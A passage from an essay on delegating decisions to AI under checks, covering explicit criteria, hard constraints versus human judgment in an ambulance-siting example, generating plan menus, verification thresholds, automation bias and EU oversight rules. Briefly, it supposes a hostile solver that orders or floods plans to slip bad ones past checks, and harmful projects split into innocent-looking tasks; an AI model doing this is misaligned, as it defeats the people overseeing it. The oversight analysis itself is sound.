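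Nguyen's main example shows how value capture differs from a change of effort. He draws on a study of the *U.S. News & World Report* law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Many law schools gave up missions such as serving poor local communities because a lower rank meant fewer applicants and donations. Their administrators may have believed in those missions as much as ever. But many prospective students stopped asking what kind of legal education they wanted and aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them.

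It is hard to tell whether someone values a ranking for itself or for what it brings. A student who cares only about rank will apply to the same schools as one who knows that employers care about it. The best evidence would come from cases where a higher rank brings no reward. Nguyen mentions the United Nations' Human Development Index, which governments worked to climb although it brought them no concrete benefit and its creators had warned that it was a gross oversimplification. Even there, a government might have wanted a better rank to impress voters.

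Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always bad, because ready-made values are clear, easy to share and motivating. But institutions design these values to be easy to count and compare rather than to suit a particular person or group. For example, a turnover target that works well across a thousand schools may be wrong for one where the staff aren't speaking to each other.

### The case for explicit criteria

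The governors' unaided judgment isn't necessarily better. The chair may favour a former colleague, the panel may tire by the fifth interview, and two governors who agree that experience matters may weight it very differently. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions, such as which prisoners would reoffend, with those of simple formulas. The formula did at least as well in almost all of them. William Grove and four colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly better in only 6 to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

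The results for hiring are similar. A 2013 review by Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found that when employers combined information about applicants by formula, the resulting scores correlated 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 when experts combined it in their heads. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs and let managers overrule the results. Managers who overruled them more often hired workers who left sooner.

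Explicit criteria also make favouritism harder. Ricardo Estrada compared teachers in Mexico who were hired by examination with those chosen at the discretion of officials and the teachers' union. Students did better in schools that received the teachers hired by examination.

This is strong evidence against leaving everything to the governors' impressions, but it doesn't justify ignoring what the records leave out. Meehl mainly compared ways of *combining* information, and a formula can use human judgments as well as records. Five governors could each interview the applicants and privately rate their skill with staff from 1 to 10. They would then add the average rating to the other scores with a weight agreed beforehand, so the chair couldn't quietly reduce it if his former colleague did badly. If each rating has an independent error of about two points, the average has an error of 2/√5,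 or about 0.9.

Chang and colleagues' results are another reason to try this. When both of the engineers' qualities were given as numbers, participants chose much as they did when neither was, so the distortion came from quantifying only one of them. But a rating based on a short interview may look as reliable as a payroll figure.

The studies that favour formulas can compare methods only on outcomes that somebody recorded, such as a supervisor's rating or how long a worker stayed. If a good worker does something that no record captures, the comparison leaves it out for both methods. Meehl thought that people should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. But Meehl also warned that people see such exceptions far too often.

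### Telling harmful narrowing from useful discipline

A decision based on fewer factors isn't necessarily worse, since some of the omitted factors may be prejudice or noise. To find out whether it is worse, somebody has to measure an outcome that wasn't part of the check.

Two experiments with bonuses for teachers had different results. In Kenya, Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer studied prizes for schools whose students did well in certain exams. Scores rose in those exams, but the teachers mainly held more preparation sessions and didn't come to work more often or set more homework. The gains disappeared after the prizes ended. In India, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman studied bonuses for better results in mathematics and language. Scores rose in both subjects, and also in science and social studies, which earned no bonus. The Kenyan teachers' response looks like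 the case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model where tasks compete, and the Indian teachers' response looks like the case where tasks help each other. Scores on the rewarded exams rose in both experiments, so those scores alone could not distinguish the two cases.

A similar experiment could test delegation to AI. Researchers would ask the governors' hiring panels at many schools to write down what they wanted from a new head and how much each quality mattered. Half the panels, chosen at random, would then get an AI system's verified report on the applicants. After each panel made its choice, the researchers would compare its reasons with its original list, and two years later they would survey the school's staff. If the panels with the report dropped more of their original aims than the others did and their staff were less happy, the narrowing was harmful. If their staff were happier, some of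 the dropped aims were probably not worth keeping.

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment. The studies of skill files and AI use show which tasks people hand over, and tests of AI-written code show what solvers neglect when they aim to pass a check. Almost all the evidence that people restate their questions, overweight numbers or adopt a metric as their own goal comes from settings without AI. The effects may be stronger with AI, because a proof seems more final than a step count. They may also be weaker, because an AI system can take a few minutes to read all 40 applicants' references and inspection reports, most of which the governors would probably have skipped.

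## Designs that check hard constraints and leave the rest to people

The school governors never decided how much the records should count, so the records took over part of their decision. A more deliberate design settles this in advance:

1. People divide the considerations into *hard constraints*, which every acceptable answer must meet and a machine can check, and *residual judgment*, which is everything else.
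2. The solver searches for answers that meet the constraints.
3. The check rejects any answer that doesn't meet them.
4. People choose among the answers that pass, or refuse them all.

Kidney exchange comes close to this, since a program enforces medical compatibility and people can decide how to break ties.

### Three ambulance stations

Suppose a county wants to open three ambulance stations and has ten possible sites, A to J. There are (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120 ways to choose three. Ambulances can reach calls within 15 minutes only in their own district. For each site, the table gives the yearly cost of a station and the share of the county's emergency calls its ambulances could reach in that time.

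| District | Possible places |
|---|---|
| North | A: $2m, 28%; B: $2m, 27%; C: $1m, 24%; D: $1m, 20% |
| Centre | E: $3m, 46%; F: $2m, 44%; G: $1m, 39% |
| South | H: $2m, 24%; I: $2m, 22%; J: $1m, 19% |

The county council sets three hard constraints, which a computer can check for any plan with a little addition.

| Hard constraint | Plans it removes | Plans left |
|---|---|---|
| One station in each district | 84 | 36 |
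| Total cost of at most $5m a year | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% of calls reached within 15 minutes | 16 | 6 |

The six remaining plans all cost $5m a year. They also differ in ways that nobody wrote down.

| Plan | Calls reached | What the constraints leave out |
|---|---|---|
| C, F, H | 92% | Sirens at H would wake the residents of a care home |
| A, F, J | 91% | Crews can't find homes to rent near A |
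| A, G, H | 91% | The housing problem at A and the care home at H |
| B, F, J | 90% | Crews at B would share a building with firefighters they already work well with |
| B, G, H | 90% | The shared building at B and the care home at H |
| C, F, I | 90% | The village at I lost its only doctor last year |

A solver set to reach as many calls as possible would return C, F and H. The council may prefer C, F and I, but then 2% more of the callers would wait longer than 15 minutes, and someone has to decide whether that is worth it.

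Real constraints are similar. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) requires two ambulances within ten minutes of every region and allows at most two at each station. Real problems are often larger, though. *Optimizing Server Locations in Spatial Queues* (2025) places nine ambulances among 17 stations in St. Paul, Minnesota, which allows 24,310 possible placements if no station gets more than one.

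A real case from Iceland shows why people need to see more than the best plan. Gunnarsson, Björnsdóttir and colleagues (2023), in *Locating helicopter ambulance bases in Iceland*, considered 21 airports and airstrips. The best pair of bases in their model was Húsafell and Grímsstaðir, which would reach 97% of emergencies within an hour. But Grímsstaðir is a farm settlement with a very harsh climate and no services nearby, so a base there isn't feasible. The pair also leaves out Reykjavík Airport, where the country's existing base is almost certain to stay.

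Keeping the helicopter base in Reykjavík and adding one at Akureyri would cover 94.2% of emergencies, while adding one at Egilsstaðir instead would cover 88.5%. Akureyri has a hospital and the services a base needs. A base at Egilsstaðir would do more for people in the east, who have little advanced emergency care. Gunnarsson and colleagues consider either town an efficient and fair choice. They calculated the percentages by assuming that every base always has a helicopter ready, so even the part of the decision a computer can check depends on a simplified model.

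### One plan, a menu or a set of trade-offs

In the simplest version, the solver returns one plan that passes the check, and people can accept or veto it. Suppose the council would be happy only with B, F, J or C, F, I. A solver that offers the six plans in random order needs 2⅓ offers on average to reach one of these. A hostile solver can offer the other four first, and the council may give in and accept one of them. The council also doesn't learn from a veto what other plans are available.

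In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) argued that a planning problem often has many solutions that score almost equally well but would have drastically different results in practice. Some may be much better than others on matters that the model omits. They proposed using the computer to produce a menu of a few good plans that differ as much as possible, and tried this on a land use problem from a regional planning commission.

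Energy planners now use the idea widely. They first find the lowest possible cost, v\*, and then look for very different plans that cost at most v\*(1 + ε). If the cheapest plan costs $100 million and ε is 0.1, any plan costing up to $110 million qualifies. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), which applies the method to power grids, points out that the cost differences between such plans can be much smaller than the uncertainty in the problem. In that case, the plan with the lowest calculated cost may not actually be the cheapest.

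Another version shows the best available trade-offs. If the council keeps the rule about districts but drops its limits on cost and coverage, the solver can report the highest coverage at each price: 82% for $3m, 87% for $4m, 92% for $5m, 96% for $6m and 98% for $7m. The council can then see that going from $3m to $4m adds five percentage points of coverage, while going from $6m to $7m adds only two. It would not have seen this if the solver had worked to a fixed budget.

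*Supporting Fair and Efficient Emergency Medical Services in a Large Heterogeneous Region* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of this kind built for Friuli Venezia Giulia, a region of north-eastern Italy with both cities and remote mountain valleys. The tool keeps efficiency and fairness separate, so managers can see the options before deciding how much weight to give each. Such regions typically have to trade off backup ambulances for busy towns against a single ambulance within reach of the countryside, according to *Improving ambulance coverage in a mixed urban-rural region in Norway* (van den Berg, Fiskerstrand and colleagues, 2019).

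A set of best trade-offs may omit the best plan overall, a weakness Brill (1979) had already described in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*. If a model leaves something out, the best plan may look inferior on everything the model includes. At $5m, the county's set contains only plans C, F and H, because the other five cost the same and reach fewer calls. A council shown only these three would never see the plan that puts a station in the village without a doctor.

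### What a menu leaves out

A menu of different plans can also miss the real goal. Brill, Chang and Hopkins's Hop, Skip and Jump method penalizes each element of a plan according to how often earlier plans have used it, then looks for an acceptable plan with the smallest total penalty. Suppose the method starts with C, F, H in the county, giving each of those places a penalty of 1. Four of the other plans reuse one of these places and have a total penalty of 1, while C, F, I reuses two and has a penalty of 2. If the method picks B, F, J next, the third plan is A, G, H.

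No matter how the method breaks the tie for second place, the plan C, F, I is never among the first three. The method treats it as nearly the same as the first plan because the two differ in only one place, even though they are completely different to the people who live at I.

Larger menus can have much larger gaps. *ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) tested several methods on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, to explore which mixes of six kinds of power generation the country could build at close to the lowest cost. Each method ran for up to 200 rounds, and Hop, Skip and Jump performed worst. Someone who relied on its plans could have concluded that building a lot of wind power ruled out gas and solar, although a plan with large amounts of all three was within the cost limit.

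Their own method, ORACLE, keeps two outlines of the set of acceptable plans. The inner outline contains only plans confirmed as acceptable, and the outer one excludes only plans that have been ruled out. The method repeatedly explores where the gap between the two is widest, and the size of that gap always shows how much it might still be missing. After 144 rounds the gap was about 0.1 gigawatts, while no other method got below 1 gigawatt. *G-ORACLE* (2026) presents a faster method for the same task.

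ORACLE works only if any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. This is true of amounts of wind and solar power in such models, but the county can't build half a station at F and half at G. The method also explores only the quantities that an analyst has chosen, so it would leave out the care home unless somebody thought to include it.

One remedy is to ask people what matters to them before generating the options. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, did this for the energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum, a large German campus. They interviewed eleven people from different parts of the institution, then used the answers to generate 691 plans costing up to 30% more than the cheapest. In a second round of interviews, they worked out how much weight each person gave to each objective and ranked the plans accordingly.

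The cheapest plan ranked between about 50th and 200th, depending on the person. No plan was in everyone's top 10%, but every plan in anyone's top 10% used a deep geothermal plant and the waste heat from a data centre at full capacity. So the large set of plans helped separate what people agreed on from what they would have to argue about.

Nobody can read 691 energy plans closely, so Bergup and colleagues ranked them with a formula fitted to the interviews, which replaced much of the judgment left to people with calculation. The model also didn't include technical reliability, which several people had called important. Others had suggested heat storage or waste heat from a sewage plant, but the researchers had to leave these out because they lacked data.

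People can also query the solver instead of reading a long list of plans. If the council asks whether any acceptable plan has a station at I, the solver can return the plan C, F, I, and the check confirms it at once. As with the registrar's timetables, a "no" is harder to check. With 120 plans, or even 24,310, the county can run the check on every one itself, but it can't do this for much larger problems.

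Asking several solvers reduces the chance that they all miss the same plan, but only if they fail in different ways. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a way to measure this for AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. The *coincident-failure ratio* is the rate at which flaws get past both systems, divided by the rate expected if their failures were independent. The same arithmetic applies to solvers. If two solvers each miss a plan 10% of the time, both would miss it 1% of the time if their failures were independent, and 5% of the time if the ratio were 5.

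Ghanem warns that two organisations can be completely separate and still share blind spots if they use the same model or train their models on the same public data. Measurements on pairs of AI systems give some support for this, but his broader claim is a hypothesis: that AI systems which build, defend and test software fail together. Testing the solvers on cases with known answers would show how independent they are, but only for the kinds of case tested.

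### AI critics and costly checks

The judgments that formal checks can't make don't all have to go straight to people. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed a design in which a language model suggests a plan and a set of "critics" examine it. *Hard critics* check conditions such as timing and resources. *Soft critics*, which may be language models themselves, comment on things like style and preferences. A controller collects the objections and sends them back to the first model, which tries again.

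The language models of the time were poor planners. In one set of tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked on average. In a block-stacking task, feedback from a hard critic raised the success rate to 82% within 15 rounds. Those figures are a poor guide to today's models, but the division of labour is still relevant. The system can return a plan once every hard critic has passed it, even if a soft critic still objects, so the guarantee covers only what the hard critics check. The system can find a good plan only if the model suggests one.

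Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop of suggestions and objections because taking part would use too much of their time and they might unintentionally steer the model to an answer. Instead, people help to build the models that the critics use and to complete the description of each problem. In the county, a soft critic could read residents' letters and warn the council about the care home. This would be very useful if there were thousands of plans to sort, but it would also hand part of the council's judgment to an AI system.

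*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a model can justify its own unsafe plan when asked to criticise it. A soft critic based on a different model should help, to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. The hard critics may not be independent either. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote hard critics that, after small repairs, worked as well as the existing ones. Such critics could share the model's misreading of a request, as AI-written specifications can.

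The part of the design that checks hard constraints has since become stronger. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) has language models write planning programs together with proofs that they work on every valid problem of a given type. This makes it safer to rely on the hard constraints, but it doesn't help with the care home.

Another variant saves people's attention for doubtful cases. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) distinguish *weak verification*, which is fast but unreliable, from *strong verification*, such as careful inspection by a person, which they treat as correct. The weak check gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The system accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to the strong check.

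Suppose an answer's score, W, is an accurate probability that the answer is right, so that 90% of answers that score 0.9 are right. Suppose also that an inspection counts as a loss of 1, a wrong rejection as 5, and a wrong acceptance as 20. The expected loss is then 20(1 − W) for accepting an answer, 5W for rejecting it, and 1 for inspecting it. Accepting has the lowest expected loss when W is above 0.95, and rejecting has the lowest when W is below 0.2. A person inspects the answers that score in between.

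Real scores are rarely this accurate, so the algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues developed adjusts the two thresholds as it learns from the strong checks. It also sends a few answers with very high or very low scores to the strong check at random, since otherwise it couldn't detect its mistakes there. On small sudoku puzzles, running the strong check on every step solved 44.2% of the puzzles, with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, 46% fewer. The weak check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems in their tests, the weak scores were less decisive and the reduction in strong checks was smaller.

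However the solver behaves, the algorithm limits the share of bad answers that it accepts, apart from an error that shrinks over time. But the limit applies only on average. If it is 1% and a hostile solver submits 1,000 bad plans, about ten can get through, and all ten might harm the same remote villages. The guarantee therefore suits decisions that people make every day, such as approving ambulance rosters, but offers little protection to a county that chooses its ambulance stations once in twenty years.

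### Dividing a task until each part can be checked

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose "contract-first decomposition" as a way to leave less unchecked. Under this method, nobody delegates a task until there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complicated to verify, the system keeps dividing the task until each part suits an available check, such as a software test or a formal proof.

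Suppose the county divides its problem by district. Each district's solver gets a third of the $5m and has to find the place that reaches the most calls. With $1.67m each, the solvers can afford only the cheapest places, so they return C, G and J. Each answer is the best possible and easy to verify, but together they reach only 82% of calls, short of the 90% the council requires.

Adding up the three results reveals this loss. The county can also prevent it by setting regional targets that add up to the council's constraints. For example, it can require the north to reach 24% of calls for $1m, the centre 44% for $2m and the south 22% for $2m. Those targets total 90% and $5m, so any three answers that pass will meet the council's constraints.

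But now only two plans can pass: C, F, H and C, F, I. The other four acceptable plans, including the one with the shared building at B, are ruled out. Whoever divided the budget made most of the decision, perhaps thinking it was only preparatory arithmetic.

Unwritten considerations are harder to protect because some of them apply only to the plan as a whole. Whether the three crews could support one another after a motorway pile-up depends on all three locations, so no district's contract would mention it. Simon warned about neglecting such connections between parts. Tomašev and colleagues describe a deliberate version of this problem, in which someone divides a harmful project into tasks that each look innocent, and the purpose becomes visible only when the results are combined.

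The proposed system would mark some parts for people to judge, and its designers accept that even precise criteria can leave people arguing about a subjective task. For such disputes, they propose deposits and a panel of human experts or AI systems. A panel can decide whether a contractor deserves payment, but even if every contractor did what the contract required, the council still wouldn't know whether the contracts together achieved what it wanted.

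To test for this kind of loss, the county could give the reassembled plan to people who know the original request but haven't seen the contracts. They would compare it with a few plans from solvers that worked on the whole problem. This would take much of the effort that dividing the problem was meant to save, so it makes sense mainly for decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Choosing what to make a constraint

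A hard constraint allows no trade-off. The plan C, E, J costs $5m and reaches 89% of calls, so the check rejects it for being one percentage point short, whatever its other merits. The budget similarly rules out nine plans that another $1m a year would allow, including A, F, H, which reaches 96%.

The county can find such cases by loosening each limit slightly and running the check again. Lowering the coverage limit to 89%, for example, adds two plans. But this gives the council more to read, and it gives people who dislike a limit an argument for waiving it. These are good reasons to loosen only limits chosen for convenience, such as round numbers, and not legal minimums.

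Fairness can be a hard constraint or be left to people to judge. *The Capacitated p-Location Problem with Territorial Coverage Constraints* (2026) makes it a constraint by requiring at least one facility in every area where this is possible. The county's district rule does the same by guaranteeing each district a station, but it also removed 84 of the 120 plans before anyone had seen them.

Gunnarsson and colleagues made fairness part of the objective instead. One of their models counted only the people a helicopter could reach in time, while the other also took into account how far away everyone else was. With a 45-minute limit and two bases, the first model placed the second base at Sauðárkrókur, which left eastern Iceland largely uncovered, and the other placed it further east. This approach allows trade-offs, but someone has to set the weights, and it no longer guarantees anything to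 a particular area.

Nothing guarantees that a plan will satisfy a consideration the council leaves to judgment. If the members forget to ask about the care home, no later step will catch the omission, and a solver that minimises cost will not rule out H on its own. The council could make this concern a constraint too, such as "no station within 300 metres of a care home", but that would remove three of the six plans, even if thicker windows would have solved the problem.

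It could instead require members to record a view on each item on a list before approving a plan. This is cheaper and leaves room for thicker windows. But it covers only the listed items, and a member can write "no concerns" about an item without thinking about it.

The council can also examine a random sample of the 114 rejected plans to look for good ones that its constraints wrongly excluded. If members often prefer these to the six that passed, the limits are probably wrong. But a sample of ten has only about a 9% chance of including any particular rejected plan, so it is much more useful for detecting a bad set of limits than for finding a single excellent plan.

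## How well people exercise the judgment left to them

When the county's council members review the six ambulance plans, they know a computer has confirmed what each one costs and how many calls it reaches. Although one plan has passed every test so far, somebody still has to notice that its sirens at H would wake the residents of a care home.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simple flight simulator, and some had a computer that announced when a gauge needed attention. The computer did not announce six such events. Students with the computer responded correctly to 59% of these, compared with 97% for students without it, although both groups could see the same gauges. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed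 the research in 2010 and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

Experience seems to help. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists mammograms with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced chose correctly 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

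In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half received advice from a language model with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was all correct. The trial had no group without advice, so it measures the harm from bad advice but can't show whether having an adviser is itself harmful.

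*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with AI 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Across the experiments, the combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when they were not.

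This is mildly encouraging for a hybrid design, which leaves people the considerations they presumably know more about. But in nearly all the experiments, the person and the AI did the same task. Only three divided the work in advance, as the county does, which is too few to show much. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has since overtaken people at many such tasks, so more of these combinations would probably now do worse than AI alone.

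### Faults that the check leaves behind

A good check makes faults rarer, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Council members who have approved fifty verified plans without finding anything wrong may search the next one less thoroughly, even if they trust the computer no more than they did at first.

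None of these experiments labeled part of an answer "verified" and measured how closely people examined the rest. The nearest well-known evidence comes from Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020), who showed people true and false news headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. Without any labels, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, the figure for unmarked false headlines rose to 36.2%, probably because readers assumed that somebody had checked those too. When many of the true headlines also carried a "true" label, it fell to 26.9%.

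The county might therefore mark what nobody has checked. A label such as "Cost and coverage proved; noise and staff housing not examined" is less likely to mislead than "verified". But readers judged each headline separately, while council members would see unchecked features alongside others that had passed in the same plan, so the effect could be stronger or weaker. The county could test this cheaply by giving the same plans to two groups of residents, telling only one group about the proof, and counting how many in each group ask what is next door to H.

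### Workers who check too little for good reasons

Huang and colleagues show that people can check too little without any bias. The workers in their model know how reliable the AI is and how good they are at catching its mistakes. Suppose a county analyst has to report whether a proposed site would cause trouble for its neighbours. She is right with probability h if she does the work herself, and the AI is right with probability m. She gives the work to the AI with probability d and checks the result with effort s, which catches a share φ(s) of the AI's mistakes. When she catches one, she redoes the work herself. The report is right with probability

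(1 − d)h + d[m + (1 − m)φ(s)h].

She chooses d and s to get the best balance between being right and saving effort. Her employer also wants both, but puts more weight on her being right than she does.

In the paper's main example, h is 75% and m is 65%. A right report is worth 14 units more than a wrong one to the worker and 26 units more to the employer, who bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. If the worker spends s units on checking, she catches a share φ(s) = 2αs / (1 + 2αs) of the mistakes, where α is her skill at checking. If doing the work herself costs 1.3 units, three analysts who differ only in α would behave as follows.

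| Skill at checking (α) | Her best choice | AI mistakes she catches | Reports that are right | Value to her | Value to her employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | Do the work herself | – | 75% | 3.20 | 7.11 |
| 0.24 | Delegate and check a little | 20% | 70% | 3.22 | 6.06 |
| 1.00 | Delegate and check more | 61% | 81% | 4.28 | 8.72 |

The second analyst is slightly better at checking than the first, but her reports are worse. When she delegates, she saves 0.70 units of effort and loses 0.68 from lower accuracy, so she benefits slightly. Her employer gains 0.21 from the saved effort but loses 1.26 from the lower accuracy.

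The switch is sudden because, for a given amount of checking, her payoff changes in proportion to d. If delegating a little raises her payoff, delegating everything raises it most. In an extension of the model that adds a growing penalty for heavier delegation, the change is gradual, but some workers still delegate too much.

Better AI can also make the reports worse. An analyst who can't catch any mistakes does the work herself when the AI is right 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 66%, she is better off delegating everything, and her share of correct reports falls from 75% to 66%. The loss disappears only when the AI becomes as accurate as she is.

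Huang and colleagues have little evidence that real workers behave this way. They fit the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. The AI alone did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI did so in 15, while taking about a third less time. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the researchers present the exercise as a way to estimate the model's parameters, not to test the model.

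The model doesn't include a mechanical check, but the same arithmetic suggests what effect one would have. Suppose the check makes the AI correct 20 of every 35 wrong reports, so that 85% are now right. The second analyst then has fewer mistakes to find, and the benefit to her from the first small amount of checking falls from about 1.5 times the effort it took to about 0.7 times, so she stops checking. The share of reports that are right still rises overall, from 70% to 85%, but all the remaining mistakes, which only a person could have caught, get through.

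This may be a good trade-off for routine reports, but it is a bad one if a remaining mistake could be as serious as closing the wrong hospital, since an employer who looks only at the share of correct reports will see an improvement. Huang and colleagues find that paying workers to check reduces the harm when the employer can observe the checking. But an employer can usually observe how long someone spends on a plan more easily than whether she is thinking about it.

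### Whether AI can supply the judgment

If people won't look closely at what the check leaves out, perhaps another AI system could. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* on proposals for AI safety research, where there is often no way to score the results. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated 135 proposals written by a Claude model. Four of them rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. The test consists of 92 pairs where one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

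Researchers who had not taken part in that person's discussion agreed with the choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, plus or minus about ten points. Most of the other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The human figure applies to pairs of proposals that the researchers selected because the choice seemed clear. Before the discussions, and counting judgments at every level of confidence, the raters agreed only 53% of the time on proposals that answered the same question, barely better than chance. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a co-author accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over. The test also measures agreement with experts, who could all be wrong about which project would succeed.

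Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The models seem to have overvalued the most explicit standard available, much as Chang and colleagues' participants overvalued whichever quality was expressed as a number.

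Newer models have not closed the gap. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, and later models did no better in a November 2026 rerun. Models have improved much faster at research judgment when the results are scored. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives models a fixed problem and measures how well they choose experiments and learn from them. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing has twice the expert's "taste" on this measure. The taste of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The two tests differ in many ways, but together they suggest that AI is improving least at the judgments that a hybrid design leaves to people.

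AI may do better when the judgment is about what one person wants and that person can explain it. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026), 15 people trained an AI agent to decide for them whether doctors should try to restart their heart. They agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time across five imagined situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. Earlier research found that human proxies, usually relatives, misstate a patient's wishes in about a third of cases.

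That comparison favours the agent, because its users had just told it what they wanted, while a relative may have to guess years later. Some of the situations were probably also easy. But if the registrar's office explained its concerns to such an agent, it could examine every timetable without getting bored. The county would have more trouble, because its residents disagree and an agent trained by one of them would represent only that person. Some of Sim and colleagues' participants wanted a human to sign off on the agent's decisions, but that human could also show automation bias.

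### Rules that require human oversight

Many governments deal with the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and shift the blame for their mistakes to the official who was supposed to notice them. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then have to approve.

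This is a sensible place to put the burden of proof, but a strict version could block a system that makes fewer mistakes than the unaided officials it would replace. The evidence should compare the system's mistakes with those of the officials.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

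The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate provision covers systems meant for public authorities. A recruitment system that a private school bought in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

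Whether Article 14 applies to a decision depends on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The school governors' system for comparing applicants would count as recruitment. The county's solver probably wouldn't be covered, because the list includes systems that dispatch ambulances but doesn't mention ones that decide where to station them.

Where the article does apply, it deals with only part of the problem. People can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it, and the doctors in the Pakistani trial made more mistakes with bad advice despite their training. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems must also make sure that the overseers are competent, but a competent overseer may still have little reason to check, like Huang and colleagues' second analyst. The article also doesn't expressly require anyone to tell the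 overseers what the specification left out, although a regulator could treat those omissions as one of the system's limits. A regulator could also read "effectively" as requiring evidence that the oversight works, but the article doesn't say what evidence would be enough.

Planted faults could help measure how well people exercise this judgment. Airports insert fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice them, which also makes weapons seem less rare. The governors' supplier could similarly add an invented applicant with excellent exam results and a reference that describes him bullying his staff. After shortlisting but before any interviews, it would tell each panel that he was invented, and count how many panels had shortlisted him.
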